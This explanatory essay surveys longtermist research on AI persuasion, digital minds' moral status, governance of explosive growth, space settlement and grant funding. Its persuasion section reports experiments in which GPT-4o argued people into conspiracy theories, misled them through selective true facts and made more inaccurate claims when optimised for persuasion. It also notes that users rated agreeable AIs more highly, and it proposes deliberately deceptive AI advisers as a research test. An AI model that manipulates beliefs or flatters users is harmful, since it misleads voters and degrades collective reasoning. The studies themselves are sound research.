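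Instinct is a poor guide to which systems deserve concern. People more readily attribute minds to things that have eyes, look cute or move at about human speed. They may therefore feel undeserved sympathy for a companion chatbot and none for a trading program with a richer inner life. People also tend to deny minds to things they find useful. The Sentience Institute's survey, which Finnveden quoted, found that 18.8% of respondents believed current AI systems were sentient, 57.4% supported welfare standards for sentient AI, and 84.7% thought AI should be subservient to humans.

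Because people could wrongly deny AI systems moral status or wrongly grant it, it makes sense to begin with reversible protections. A company that stores a model for ten years and then learns that it never felt anything has wasted only some disk space, but a country that gives millions of such systems the vote may not be able to take it back. AI systems could also be protected from cruelty without being given the vote, as animals already are. Bostrom and Shulman thought it was too early even to call for government regulation, and wanted companies to try voluntary measures while researchers learned more. Voting rights would require much stronger evidence that the systems have interests of their own, and a workable rule for counting copies.

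## Persuasion and the quality of collective reasoning

A country deciding whether copied digital minds may vote needs citizens who can follow the arguments and change their views when they are wrong. AI could weaken both abilities even while doing what its users ask. A chatbot that misleads voters for a campaign is aligned with the campaign, and an assistant that hides unwelcome news from its user may be following that user's instructions.

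Finnveden's list on epistemics, which Forethought published in January 2024, also gives reasons for optimism. Developers may be able to make AI more reliably honest than people usually are. Cheap AI labour could gather overwhelming evidence on questions that are now too expensive to study so thoroughly. Because researchers can control what an AI system has seen, they could train one only on text written before a certain date, ask it to predict what happened next, and learn which ways of reasoning tend to give the right answer.

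### How obedient AI could damage reasoning

Finnveden expected AI to become significantly better than people at persuasion if it kept improving, partly because it could learn from more conversations than any human has ever had. Companies, political parties and governments could use such a system to argue for whatever they liked. People's beliefs might then depend less on the evidence and more on who controlled the most persuasive AI.

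People could protect themselves by letting an AI assistant choose what they read, but some would ask it to shield them from views they find reprehensible, and some of those views might be correct. A slave owner in 1750 with such an assistant could have told it to hide every argument for abolition, and might never have changed his mind. Finnveden also saw a risk that some communities would press their members to use such filters.

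Even tools meant to improve reasoning could reinforce people's mistakes. Finnveden, for example, wanted AI to point out contradictions in a person's views, but acknowledged that this could make the person more extreme. Someone who believes one conspiracy theory often has to accept several more to keep their views consistent.

Reasoning could also decay because false beliefs no longer reduce people's influence. Until now, people have needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain influence and keep it. The connection is loose, as Finnveden noted, since religions with many false beliefs have spread and sometimes helped their followers compete. Suppose, for illustration, that two communities start with equal wealth, and one loses 1% of its wealth each year, relative to the other, because of false beliefs about the economy. After a century, it holds about 27% of their combined wealth. If AI invests equally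 well for both, that community still holds half, even if its members keep their false beliefs.

### Christiano's case for decoupling

Paul Christiano had described this loss of pressure in 2021 as a drawback of a plan he favoured, which was to separate deliberation from competition. He used "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements. Competition, which includes making money, running campaigns and fighting wars, pushes people to adopt whichever ideologies spread best and to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first. Christiano feared that AI would speed up competition until it derailed deliberation.

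One remedy would be for Alice and Bob to stop competing until they had worked out what they wanted, but they would also have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano thought this was too ambitious to rely on. He proposed that they keep competing but prevent it from influencing their thinking. People can do this only to a limited extent today, because years of competition change them.

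Christiano saw alignment as one step towards decoupling deliberation from competition, because aligned AI could make this much easier. People could let their AI earn money, fight if necessary and keep them safe while they took as long as they liked to decide what they ultimately wanted. They would lose nothing by staying out of the competition themselves, because their own efforts would add so little to the AI's. With misaligned AI, the future would depend on whatever goals the most competent systems happened to have.

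Persuasion complicates this plan because Alice and Bob need to talk in order to deliberate. They can learn from each other, but each can also select facts and play on the other's fears. This gives each a reason to become smarter faster than is wise, to manipulate the other or avoid being manipulated. Christiano did not think alignment solved this. Alice and Bob could think separately for a long time, but one of them might turn hostile before they met again. They could also agree on limits to manipulation, preferably before either began to suspect the other.

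One reader pointed out that an obedient AI gives rivals a reason to try to change its owner's intentions, since doing so would also change what the AI does. In a strange enough situation, the owner might not know what they wanted, and the AI would have to ask them to deliberate about the contest it was supposed to shield them from.

Decoupling also removes a check on bad thinking. A community that reasons terribly would normally lose influence, but if AI protects its resources, it can spend them on projects that nobody really likes. Christiano found this scary, though he still favoured decoupling. He suggested that careful people could look for choices of theirs that would make them lose in open competition, and think hard about whether they still endorsed those choices. Countries might also keep competing in safer ways, such as trying to be good places to live.

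Wei Dai was more worried. He argued that modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because other societies lost wars or wanted to catch up. Without that pressure, standards might drift as fashions in clothing do, since people hold some beliefs partly to show what kind of person they are. Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of permanent backsliding. Many of the cases of backsliding he could think of involved violence or insecure property, which successful decoupling would prevent. His reply is a fair reading of the historical record, but no society in that record had machines that could manage all its affairs.

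### Changing minds about conspiracies

The evidence about persuasion is much better, because researchers can measure persuasion in an experiment. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 conspiracy believers discuss their beliefs with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence against each person's particular reasons. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. It appeared even in people with deeply entrenched beliefs, who also became less inclined to believe in conspiracies they had not discussed. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

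This could mean that truth has an advantage, or that AI can argue people into almost anything. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested the second possibility in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief, on a 0–100 scale, for three of the experiments.

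| AI system | Arguing for the conspiracy | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Standard GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them. The truth still had some advantages. With GPT-4o's safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, belief in the theory fell below its starting level. The more recent GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies.

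A simple instruction to be accurate cut the harmful effect by roughly two-thirds. But the model still raised belief by 4.6 points, even though only about 6% of its checked claims were clearly false. Evidently, it could mislead people even when most of what it told them was fairly accurate, perhaps by choosing which facts to mention.

The same experiments offer some evidence about tools that confirm what users already think. Participants rated the AI that argued for their conspiracy theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and rated its arguments as stronger. They had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the opposing AI had to challenge their judgement. A company that wants satisfied users therefore has a reason to build an AI that agrees with them. However, the researchers chose which AI each person talked to, and nobody used it over a period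 of months. The earlier study also showed that committed believers will listen to a system that disagrees with them, at least once they have agreed to the conversation.

### What makes AI persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that AI's persuasiveness depended much more on other factors than on learning each person's weaknesses, the method many people have feared. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one or more of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

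Giving the AI information about the person it was trying to persuade added less than one percentage point to its persuasive effect. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably equal in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers expected from a hundredfold increase in a model's computing power.

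In another test, a scoring model trained on earlier conversations picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the largest companies would therefore not stop a determined group with modest resources.

The most persuasive systems were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive methods would produce a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, but about 30% of the AI's claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Falsehood did not seem to help, since a model told to fabricate information was no more persuasive. The inaccuracies may be a by-product of packing so many claims into a conversation.

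Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested whether AI could beat people who persuade for a living. Their preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included debating champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000. Participants typed to a partner without knowing whether it was a person or an AI.

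| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were bad at noticing inaccurate claims and felt just as well informed by them as by accurate ones.

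The AI also changed how much people donated in the last experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7p more. Donating pennies is a much smaller decision than casting a vote or making a large gift. All the conversations were written and between strangers, so a trusted friend or a good speaker might do better against AI.

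### From a changed opinion to a permanent mistake

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about their political opinions, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The researchers could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders or any effect on donations.

An effect of 1.9 points after a single chat is impressive, but it would not transform a country. If a campaign persuaded one voter in 20 to have such a conversation several months before an election, average opinion would move by about 0.1 points out of 100. Without paying people, campaigns might also struggle to get even that many to discuss policy for 14 minutes, the typical length in the political experiments.

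Repetition could matter much more. If each conversation adds d points and a fraction r of the total effect survives until the next, then the effect just after a conversation approaches

d / (1 − r).

In the 2025 experiments, around 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If each conversation shifted someone's views by ten points, the total shift would approach about 17 points with monthly conversations, or about 49 with weekly ones if the effect faded steadily at the same rate. The weekly figure is probably far too high, because people would hear the same arguments again and opponents would answer them. In this model, the effect also fades once the conversations stop, so persuasion alone would not make a mistake permanent.

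For that to happen, something would have to prevent people from correcting the mistake. An AI assistant might filter out every correction, or people might use AI to bind themselves to a view they would otherwise have rejected later. Christiano thought the ability to lock in a poor view was the main cause of avoidable failures, and was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment. Finnveden worried that people with bad enough judgement could not recognise better methods of reasoning, and would prefer whichever method let them keep their opinions. *AI for Epistemics: the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* similarly argues that feedback loops could make collective reasoning much better or worse than it has ever been.

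No experiment tests any of this. Dai guessed that failed deliberation would easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano put the loss at about 10% from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% from harder ones. Finnveden's later estimate, at least 10%, is not far from this. These are guesses about whether people eventually recover from bad ideas, which a ten-month survey can't settle. The experiments make persuasion for hire a serious near-term concern. They give much less reason to believe in permanent failure, and the conspiracy study is some evidence against it, because corrections worked there. That evidence applies at least while people remain willing to hear corrections.

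### An organisation for even-handed investigations

Finnveden returned to the subject that August in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He distinguished between making AI better at finding the truth and helping people trust its findings by the right amount. He wrote more about the technical side but did not think it more important. He considered the work urgent mainly because most powerful people do not want an AI takeover and would be more careful if they understood the risk. He would more than halve his estimate of the chance of a takeover if he expected people to have reasonable beliefs about the risk.

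He warned that much technical work would soon become obsolete because more computing power would solve the same problem or companies would do it better. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* later went further, arguing that once AI automates research, anyone willing to spend enough on computing can quickly build powerful reasoning tools. This weakens the case for perfecting such tools by hand now, but leaves a stronger case for institutions because they need time to earn trust.

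Finnveden modelled the investigating organisation he had proposed in January on GiveWell, which many people trust because it explains its research in enough detail for outsiders to check. AI would let a small staff do this for far more subjects. A government could set up its own version, much as the United States created the Congressional Budget Office in the 1970s to give Congress a non-partisan source of information. In a survey Finnveden cited, more than 30 economists agreed that the office had issued credible forecasts about both parties' proposals, and none disagreed.

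If such an organisation wanted to know whether a proposed tax would reduce investment, it could first test its AI on older tax changes whose results the system had never seen, and publish the score. It would then release the whole investigation, with a justification for each step. Critics from different parties could repeat the work with AI systems they trusted, and everyone could see whether the answers agreed.

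Finnveden wanted people to commit to such methods before anyone knew which side the answers would favour. A party that has already accepted the test results will find it harder to call the AI unreliable when its answers count against the party's tax plan. But politicians have abandoned independent advisers before, and the proposal would not stop them from doing so again. A government agency would also need protection from a president who wanted to put loyalists in charge.

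Agreement between several AI systems could also be misleading, since they may have learned the same errors from the same text. Most readers could not check the technical work and would have to rely on someone else's endorsement. The organisation also could not judge its success by how much readers felt they had learned, because participants in the persuasion experiments felt they learned just as much from false claims. It would need to test whether people answered factual questions more accurately after reading its reports, and to publish the results when they did not.

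### Law against harmful persuasion

Finnveden was unsure what a good law would look like, but suggested starting with campaigns' paid use of AI to talk to voters in real time. The law could require the AI to cite a source for every claim and take the same positions with everyone. It could also forbid companies from paying for favourable treatment by other companies' chatbots. Voters should know when they are talking to a machine, and California already had a law requiring some disclosure.

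The rule on consistent positions looks the most practical. An inspector could pose as a pensioner and then as a student, ask a campaign's chatbot about pensions, and compare the answers. If the chatbot promised higher pensions to one and lower pension spending to the other, the inspector could report a violation without deciding which policy was better. But the rule would not stop a campaign from stressing different true facts to different voters, or catch a chatbot that told everyone the same lie.

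Requiring sources would make lying harder, but the conspiracy experiments suggest that a mostly accurate chatbot can still mislead. Disclosure may also achieve little, as Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive in research so far. Their own results suggest another possible rule, limiting paid political chatbots to short messages at human speed. Regulators could easily check compliance, and the rule might remove most of the chatbots' advantage. But it would also slow down honest chatbots that give voters useful information.

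A general ban on false statements by AI would be riskier. Finnveden thought one might work if it covered only blatant falsehoods and courts applied it reasonably, but he warned that politicians could use it to push their own agendas. The law would also be hard to enforce against foreign groups that run small persuasive models on their own computers. Narrow rules for paid campaigning therefore seem worth trying, although they would leave much of the problem unsolved.

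### Automating wisdom and philosophy

Investigating organisations and laws can do little about questions where nobody agrees on how to recognise a right answer. A 2024 essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy invited ideas about this problem. Entrants could suggest how to build a wiser AI, but judges who disagree about ethics have no agreed way to tell whether a suggestion would work.

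Finnveden proposed starting with questions whose answers people can check. Researchers could compare ways of reasoning about events a few months away, find out which kinds of argument usually lead to correct forecasts, and then apply those kinds of argument to philosophy or the distant future. Good forecasters might still be poor philosophers, so success at forecasting would be only weak evidence of skill in philosophy.

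He also proposed a harder test, in which one team would make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible while other people used it to make forecasts. If those people made terrible forecasts without noticing anything wrong, they should not trust a similar adviser on questions whose answers they could never check. Researchers have reason to run such tests soon, because they can train a new AI without the last ten years of news but can't find human volunteers who don't already know it.

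## Governing very fast growth and the settlement of space

Finnveden's governance list, which Forethought published in January 2024, starts from the worry that governments might not have time to use better methods of reasoning. Finnveden used Paul Christiano's definition of a slow AI takeoff, in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff leads to an economy growing about 30 times faster than today's. If technological progress sped up as much, a century's worth of inventions would arrive in a little over three years.

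### A treaty that takes five years

Suppose governments need five years to negotiate a treaty on small, cheap, deadly drones, one of Finnveden's examples of a technology that might arrive too fast to handle. At 30 times the old pace, the talks would span

5 years × 30 = 150 years

of technological change. It would be as if the diplomats had sat down in 1876, when Bell patented the telephone, and signed in 2026.

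This could happen even if everyone behaved well. A well-meaning minister could ask an obedient AI system for a drone law and have an excellent draft that afternoon. But if the legislature took 18 months to pass it, the world would go through 45 years' worth of change in that time, and the law might describe drones that nobody made any more. With the same number of committees, the legislature would face 30 major new technologies a year instead of one. It would also have to deal with lie detectors, mass surveillance, digital minds and an economy in which almost all income went to the owners of capital.

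AI could speed up the talks as well. Finnveden expected strong incentives to let AI systems draft proposals, negotiate and argue for their governments' positions. But governments would have only two months to finish a treaty before five years' worth of change had passed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a treaty normally takes 60 months. Analysis, drafting and bargaining take 40 of them, and AI does this work 30 times faster. Elections, ratification and winning over the public take the other 20, and AI doesn't shorten them. The treaty would still take about 21 months, nearly all of them spent on the steps that AI didn't speed up.

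| How governments negotiate | Years of change if technology moves 5 times faster | 10 times faster | 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI (60 months) | 25 | 50 | 150 |
| AI does two thirds of the work 30 times faster (21 months) | 9 | 18 | 53 |
| AI does two thirds of the work instantly (20 months) | 8 | 17 | 50 |

Once AI does the drafting, speeding up the drafting further saves almost no time. Governments would have to shorten the steps that people still do, and they can do some of this in advance. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for instance, lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. Finnveden also wanted better ways to find out what large numbers of people prefer. He mentioned Polis, an online platform that Anthropic had used to consult the public on rules for its AI. Such tools could cut months from a consultation,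 although people may not accept a result they had no time to think about.

AI might also make promises easier to believe. A government that had solved alignment could program a system to carry out a commitment and then hand control to it. This could help countries cooperate, but it could also make threats more dangerous. Traditional game theory seems to recommend committing to something crazy before your opponent does, so that giving in becomes their best choice. If both sides do this, they may be stuck with threats that neither wants to carry out. President Kennedy put the risk of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, even though he could still change his mind. Finnveden wanted people to work out norms for such situations beforehand. One of his examples was never to do something specifically because someone else doesn't want it, though he asked whether that would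 rule out economic sanctions.

### How likely is such growth?

Much of the thinking about how suddenly AI could transform the economy rests on Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the change within a year.

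He measured the distance in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power used in training with the quality of the algorithms. His best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much of it as 20% automation, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. He then estimated how fast developers would cover that distance:

- a simple calculation, with human researchers and investors doing all the work, gave about eight years;
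- a more careful model of human investment gave about 12;
- letting AI speed up research on chips and algorithms as it improved brought this down to about five;
- running the model many times with different assumptions gave a median of about three.

Davidson's own middle estimate was also three years, but he gave a one-in-ten chance to less than about four months and the same chance to more than 20 years. A government that prepared only for three years would ignore most of the outcomes he thought possible.

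The report supports only part of Finnveden's premise, because it is mainly about how quickly AI reaches human level and leaves out delays in putting AI to use. In a post on the draft, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson tentatively guessed that if AI was aligned, going from actual use in 20% of economic tasks to more than 95% would take around ten years. Regulators and cautious managers would therefore have more time than the three-year figure suggests. He expected much less delay in AI research, where developers can use their own systems immediately, so AI could still advance far beyond what the wider economy was using.

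Bottlenecks are the main reason to doubt a 30-fold speed-up. If a tenth of the work of developing technology consists of steps that AI can't speed up, such as long safety trials or opening a mine, progress can be at most ten times faster. A 30-fold speed-up would require those steps to make up no more than about a thirtieth of the work. Robots could run more trials at once, but they can't shorten a trial that has to last five years. Davidson once took a similar objection more seriously, but he came to think that AI able to do 90% of cognitive tasks would speed up AI research and attract so much money that AI could soon do the other 10% too. That is a reasonable answer for office work, but it has little bearing on physical work such as opening a mine.

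Since then, researchers who expect explosive growth have based their case less on AI improving itself. Forethought's 2025 paper on the intelligence explosion argued that AI would deliver about a century of progress in a decade once it could meaningfully replace human researchers. It held that this would happen even if developers stopped adding computing power in the near term, progress on algorithms slowed, and AI never sped up its own development. This makes fast growth more likely than it seemed when the argument depended on AI improving itself. A five-year treaty would span 50 years of change at that pace, which is ten times today's. The weakest part of the argument is the condition that AI can replace human researchers, since AI agents that attempted open-ended research in 2026 still struggled whenever an experiment refuted their first idea.

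### Warning people without starting a race

The first project on Finnveden's governance list was to investigate the case for and against explosive growth and publish the result. Researchers could examine the bottlenecks one by one, or infer from the fastest-reproducing organisms how quickly machines could copy themselves. They could also describe particular technologies that might arrive before anyone knew how to deal with them.

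Finnveden warned that this might backfire. Convincing people that explosive growth was possible would also give them a reason to get there first, and a faster race would leave everyone less time to prepare. He thought the world might already be in an unfortunate middle position, where people expected advanced AI to bring power but not growth fast enough to frighten them. On balance, he still preferred that people see what was coming.

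His warning applies to some of this research much more than the rest. A vivid account of what the winner could do with a century's worth of new weapons would probably encourage racing, whereas evidence that mining and safety trials will limit growth to five times today's rate might calm people. Finnveden also wanted someone to describe a future in which everybody could get most of what they wanted by cooperating. Publishing that description alongside the research would give frightened officials an alternative to racing.

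He then sketched several international norms that countries might adopt. The first would make it a grave violation for a country or company to start an intelligence explosion on its own. A country could start one only if most other countries agreed or if somebody else had already done so. The second exception could cause trouble, because two countries could each go ahead in the mistaken belief that the other had started. The norm needs an agreed test of what counts as starting, and inspectors whom both sides trust to apply it.

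Another proposal was to limit technological and economic growth to perhaps five times the 2023 rate, or roughly 15% a year for the economy. Hardly any country has grown faster than that for long, so the limit would not hold back ordinary development. At that speed, a century of progress would take 20 years, which would still be very hard to govern. The limit on technology would be harder to apply, since nobody has a good measure of the rate of invention and a country could develop new weapons while its economy grew slowly.

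Finnveden's third idea was a constitutional convention, which governments would call when AI reached some agreed level. He suggested 1,000 participants, drawn from countries in proportion to population, with a first round lasting a year. India and China would together have about 350 seats. The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, would have about 40, so it would have little reason to accept the result. If technology were already moving 30 times faster, the first round would span 30 years of change. The convention would therefore work only if countries had already agreed to slow down.

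All three norms require a way to check compliance, which Finnveden called a big open problem. He suggested designing chips that can't train AI, so that governments could restrict the chips that can without disrupting the rest of the economy. He also suggested working out how rivals such as the United States and China could monitor each other closely enough to detect secret research. Finally, he wanted people to ask whether each norm would do harm if only some countries supported it. For example, a speed limit that only cautious governments obeyed would let the others get ahead.

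Some of his suggestions needed no foreign agreement. The US Congress could pass a law promising not to use powerful AI to violate other countries' sovereignty by force or superhuman persuasion. He called such promises "dubiously enforceable" but thought they would make good behaviour somewhat more likely. Researchers could also publish a long list of awkward situations, such as a company discovering that it could start an intelligence explosion alone, and ask AI companies what they would do in each. If a company did not reply, researchers could put the same questions to its AI systems and publish the answers.

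### Why space came onto the agenda

Most of the resources that a fast-growing economy could use are not on Earth. Less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches this planet, according to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a profile Fin Moorhouse first published in February 2022. An economy that already used all the sunlight falling on Earth would need to double its energy use about 30 more times to use everything the Sun produces. That would take some 700 years at today's growth of about 3% a year, but only 30 years if energy use doubled every year. Energy use need not rise as fast as economic output, so this is only a rough guide to how explosive growth could make the use of space resources a question for people alive now rather than for their distant descendants.

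Karnofsky had argued in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that the technology for rapid expansion through the galaxy could arrive this century. His 2022 agenda raised the danger of countries "racing to settle the galaxy".

Moorhouse described how a race to settle space could have permanent results. People might build small, very fast probes that use local materials wherever they land to make more probes and send those on. A single burst of launches could eventually settle most of the places that anyone will ever reach. The probes might carry digital minds, or the means to create them, along with the values and form of government their makers chose.

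Even inside the solar system, a short lead could matter for a very long time. If two countries send self-copying factories to the asteroids three years apart, and each fleet doubles every year, the first country's fleet will stay eight times as large as the second's for as long as both keep doubling. If each keeps whatever it occupies, the first will end up with eight ninths of the asteroids. This outcome depends on neither country attacking the other, and nobody yet knows whether attack or defence would be easier in space.

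The profile quotes Bostrom's point that galaxies last for billions of years, so the risk of settling them badly matters far more than a delay. A century spent on a long reflection is about one hundred-millionth of ten billion years. Almost everyone could therefore gain from a pause, but a country that secretly broke it might take most of what was available, so each country would need to be confident that the others were complying.

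Moorhouse suggested requiring uncrewed missions to respond to messages from Earth after launch, so that people could correct a mistake. This would work better for slow probes than for fast ones. A signal sent a year after launch would take one more year to catch a probe travelling at half the speed of light, but 99 years to catch one travelling at 99% of the speed of light. Whoever controlled the transmitter would also have power over every settlement that obeyed its signals.

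### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

The main international agreement on space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It allows every country to explore and use space, but forbids countries to claim sovereignty over any part of it, including the Moon and the planets. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but not conventional missiles that destroy satellites.

The Outer Space Treaty leaves unclear who owns ice that a company digs out of a lunar crater. The Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to set rules for natural resources in space, but the biggest space powers did not join. In 2015 the United States passed a law giving its citizens and companies property rights in space resources, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates followed with laws to attract mining companies. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 40 countries have signed the American-led Artemis Accords on space exploration, while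 China and Russia have a rival Moon programme.

A country could also gain lasting control of territory without claiming to own it. Both groups want to build a base at the Moon's south pole, and they disagree about how anyone may claim a site. Suppose one builds first and asks others to stay several kilometres away for safety. If machines can maintain the base indefinitely, the safety zone will have much the same effect as a border. The treaty would not prevent a determined country from claiming territory outright, since any member can leave on a year's notice.

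### Whether any of this can wait

80,000 Hours itself gives strong reasons for leaving space until later. Later decisions could "wash out" today's rules, particularly if serious settlement is a long way off. People may also have better ideas by then, so a rule that lasted could do harm. The fastest forms of settlement probably require advanced AI, which could transform politics before the first probe left. Work on space is therefore easier to postpone than work on persuasion or coups, because AI that could advise on settlement would probably arrive before the technology to carry it out. Hadshar and her co-authors wanted to postpone it for similar reasons. The main exception is if AI becomes excellent at engineering but remains bad at judging how space should be divided.

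Some people who know the field also doubt that more research would change much. Jordan Stone (2025) argued in *Space Governance is not a cause area* that space policy is better understood as a speciality that helps with other problems, such as preventing war between great powers, than as a separate problem. One commenter, who expected to help fund research in the area, pointed out that governments already know that blowing up satellites is a terrible idea, and that some have tested anti-satellite weapons anyway. The commenter argued that governments lack a way to coordinate and enforce rules, and that another policy paper will not give them one.

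Moorhouse's main reply to the fear of washing out was that founding documents can last. He cited the US Constitution, which has survived while the country's population grew more than a hundredfold, but most national constitutions have not lasted nearly so long. He also suggested that countries might agree more easily about other star systems than about asteroid mining, since a government gives up nothing it expects to use soon and can show goodwill by voting generously. But an agreement made for that reason may not survive once keeping it requires governments to give up something they want.

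Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) give some support to both sides. In *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us*, they argue that the institutions governments built for space during the Cold War no longer work effectively. They are astronomers and say they are not scholars of war or international relations. If they are right, the world can't rely on the existing treaty to prevent a scramble. But the treaty's history also suggests that rules written now may not work under the conditions of several decades from now.

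As a partial answer, *How to make the future better* suggests temporary agreements, or "if… then" agreements that would take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's. These could limit launches into orbit, the use of resources elsewhere in the solar system, or expansion beyond it. Temporary agreements would also do less damage if they turned out to be bad.

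The trigger would need careful wording, because a boom in satellite internet could take the space economy past 1% of world output with nobody living or mining beyond Earth. The private space industry is already worth more than $300 billion a year, or about 0.3% of world output, and most of that comes from satellites and other services for people on Earth. A trigger based on how much material machines process beyond Earth's orbit would better fit the rule's purpose.

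Forethought's 2025 paper recommended starting early on the legal framework for property claims in space, and Moorhouse has continued to work on the subject. He published an article on space debris and "launch denial" in December 2025. The case for starting early is strongest for rules about the Moon and nearby asteroids, where companies and governments are already setting precedents, and for agreements that would let people delay irreversible launches. It makes much more sense to leave the division of the stars for later, provided that nobody sets off for them in the meantime.

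## Did priorities change? Money, people and organisations

By 2024, several researchers had named coups, digital minds, persuasion and space settlement as problems that alignment would not solve. Far fewer people worked on these problems full-time. Longtermists' funding had changed much more slowly than their writing, and hardly any large donor had set money aside for these problems.

### A fund with a wide remit

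The main exception was the short-lived FTX Future Fund (2022), which invited funding applications on 28 February 2022, four days after Karnofsky posted his eleven questions. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and MacAskill was one of its four team members. The team planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought they could give up to $1 billion. The fund's areas of interest included AI and pandemics, but also "epistemic institutions", "values and reflective processes" and space governance. The team did not rank these areas and disagreed about their order.

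By the middle of June, the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| Area | Grants and investments | Amount | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34 million | 26% |
| Pandemics and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30 million | 23% |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20 million | 15% |
| Epistemic institutions | 21 | $8 million | 6% |
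| Values and reflective processes | 13 | $3 million | 2% |
| Space governance | 7 | Under $1 million | Under 1% |
| Everything else | 54 | $36 million | 27% |

Epistemic institutions, values and space together received about 9% of the money, and much of this probably had little to do with AI. The fund's examples of work on reasoning include $2 million for a centre that employs expert forecasters and $1 million for Manifold Markets, where people bet play money on future events. Better forecasts would be useful in a fast-changing world, but neither project deals with AI that misleads voters.

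The fund's own staff chose none of the 28 grants for epistemic institutions or space. These came from the open call for applications or from "regrantors", more than 100 outsiders whom the fund gave budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. This suggests that the fund helped those topics mainly by letting other people spend its money. It does not mean that the staff looked down on the wider topics, since they chose only one of the AI grants too.

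The AI money didn't all go to alignment either. The fund paid for alignment theory at Cornell University, but also for a new survey of when experts expect machines to outperform people. One regrantor gave $5 million to Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. The fund described this as a contribution to alignment because it might teach people how to supervise AI systems, but a tool that helps people find and weigh evidence would fit equally well under epistemics. The fund can't have counted the grant there, since regrantors had spent only $4 million on epistemic institutions. Moving it would raise that area's share from 6% to about 10%.

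The fund ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Some grantees never received money they had planned around, and others had to return their grants. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), explained that Open Philanthropy had expected the fund eventually to spend tens of billions of dollars on reducing global catastrophic risks. Without the fund, he wrote, Open Philanthropy's estimate of future money for that work fell by more than half. The wider topics also lost the regrantors, who could fund an unusual idea without first persuading a foundation to adopt a new cause.

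### What the largest funder paid for

Open Philanthropy's recommended grants grew from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, about half of which went to charities that GiveWell recommends (Open Philanthropy 2023). In 2023 the total passed $750 million.

At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy began to reconsider how much of its money should go to catastrophic risks. Berger explained that it usually assumes logarithmic returns, so if a field's funding falls by 1%, the next grant does about 1% more good. On that assumption, the loss of more than half the expected money made each remaining dollar more than twice as valuable. Open Philanthropy decided to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years if it could find good enough grants. In 2023 it mainly hired people to look for such grants. Its grants in this area had grown more than sevenfold between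 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff making them had only doubled.

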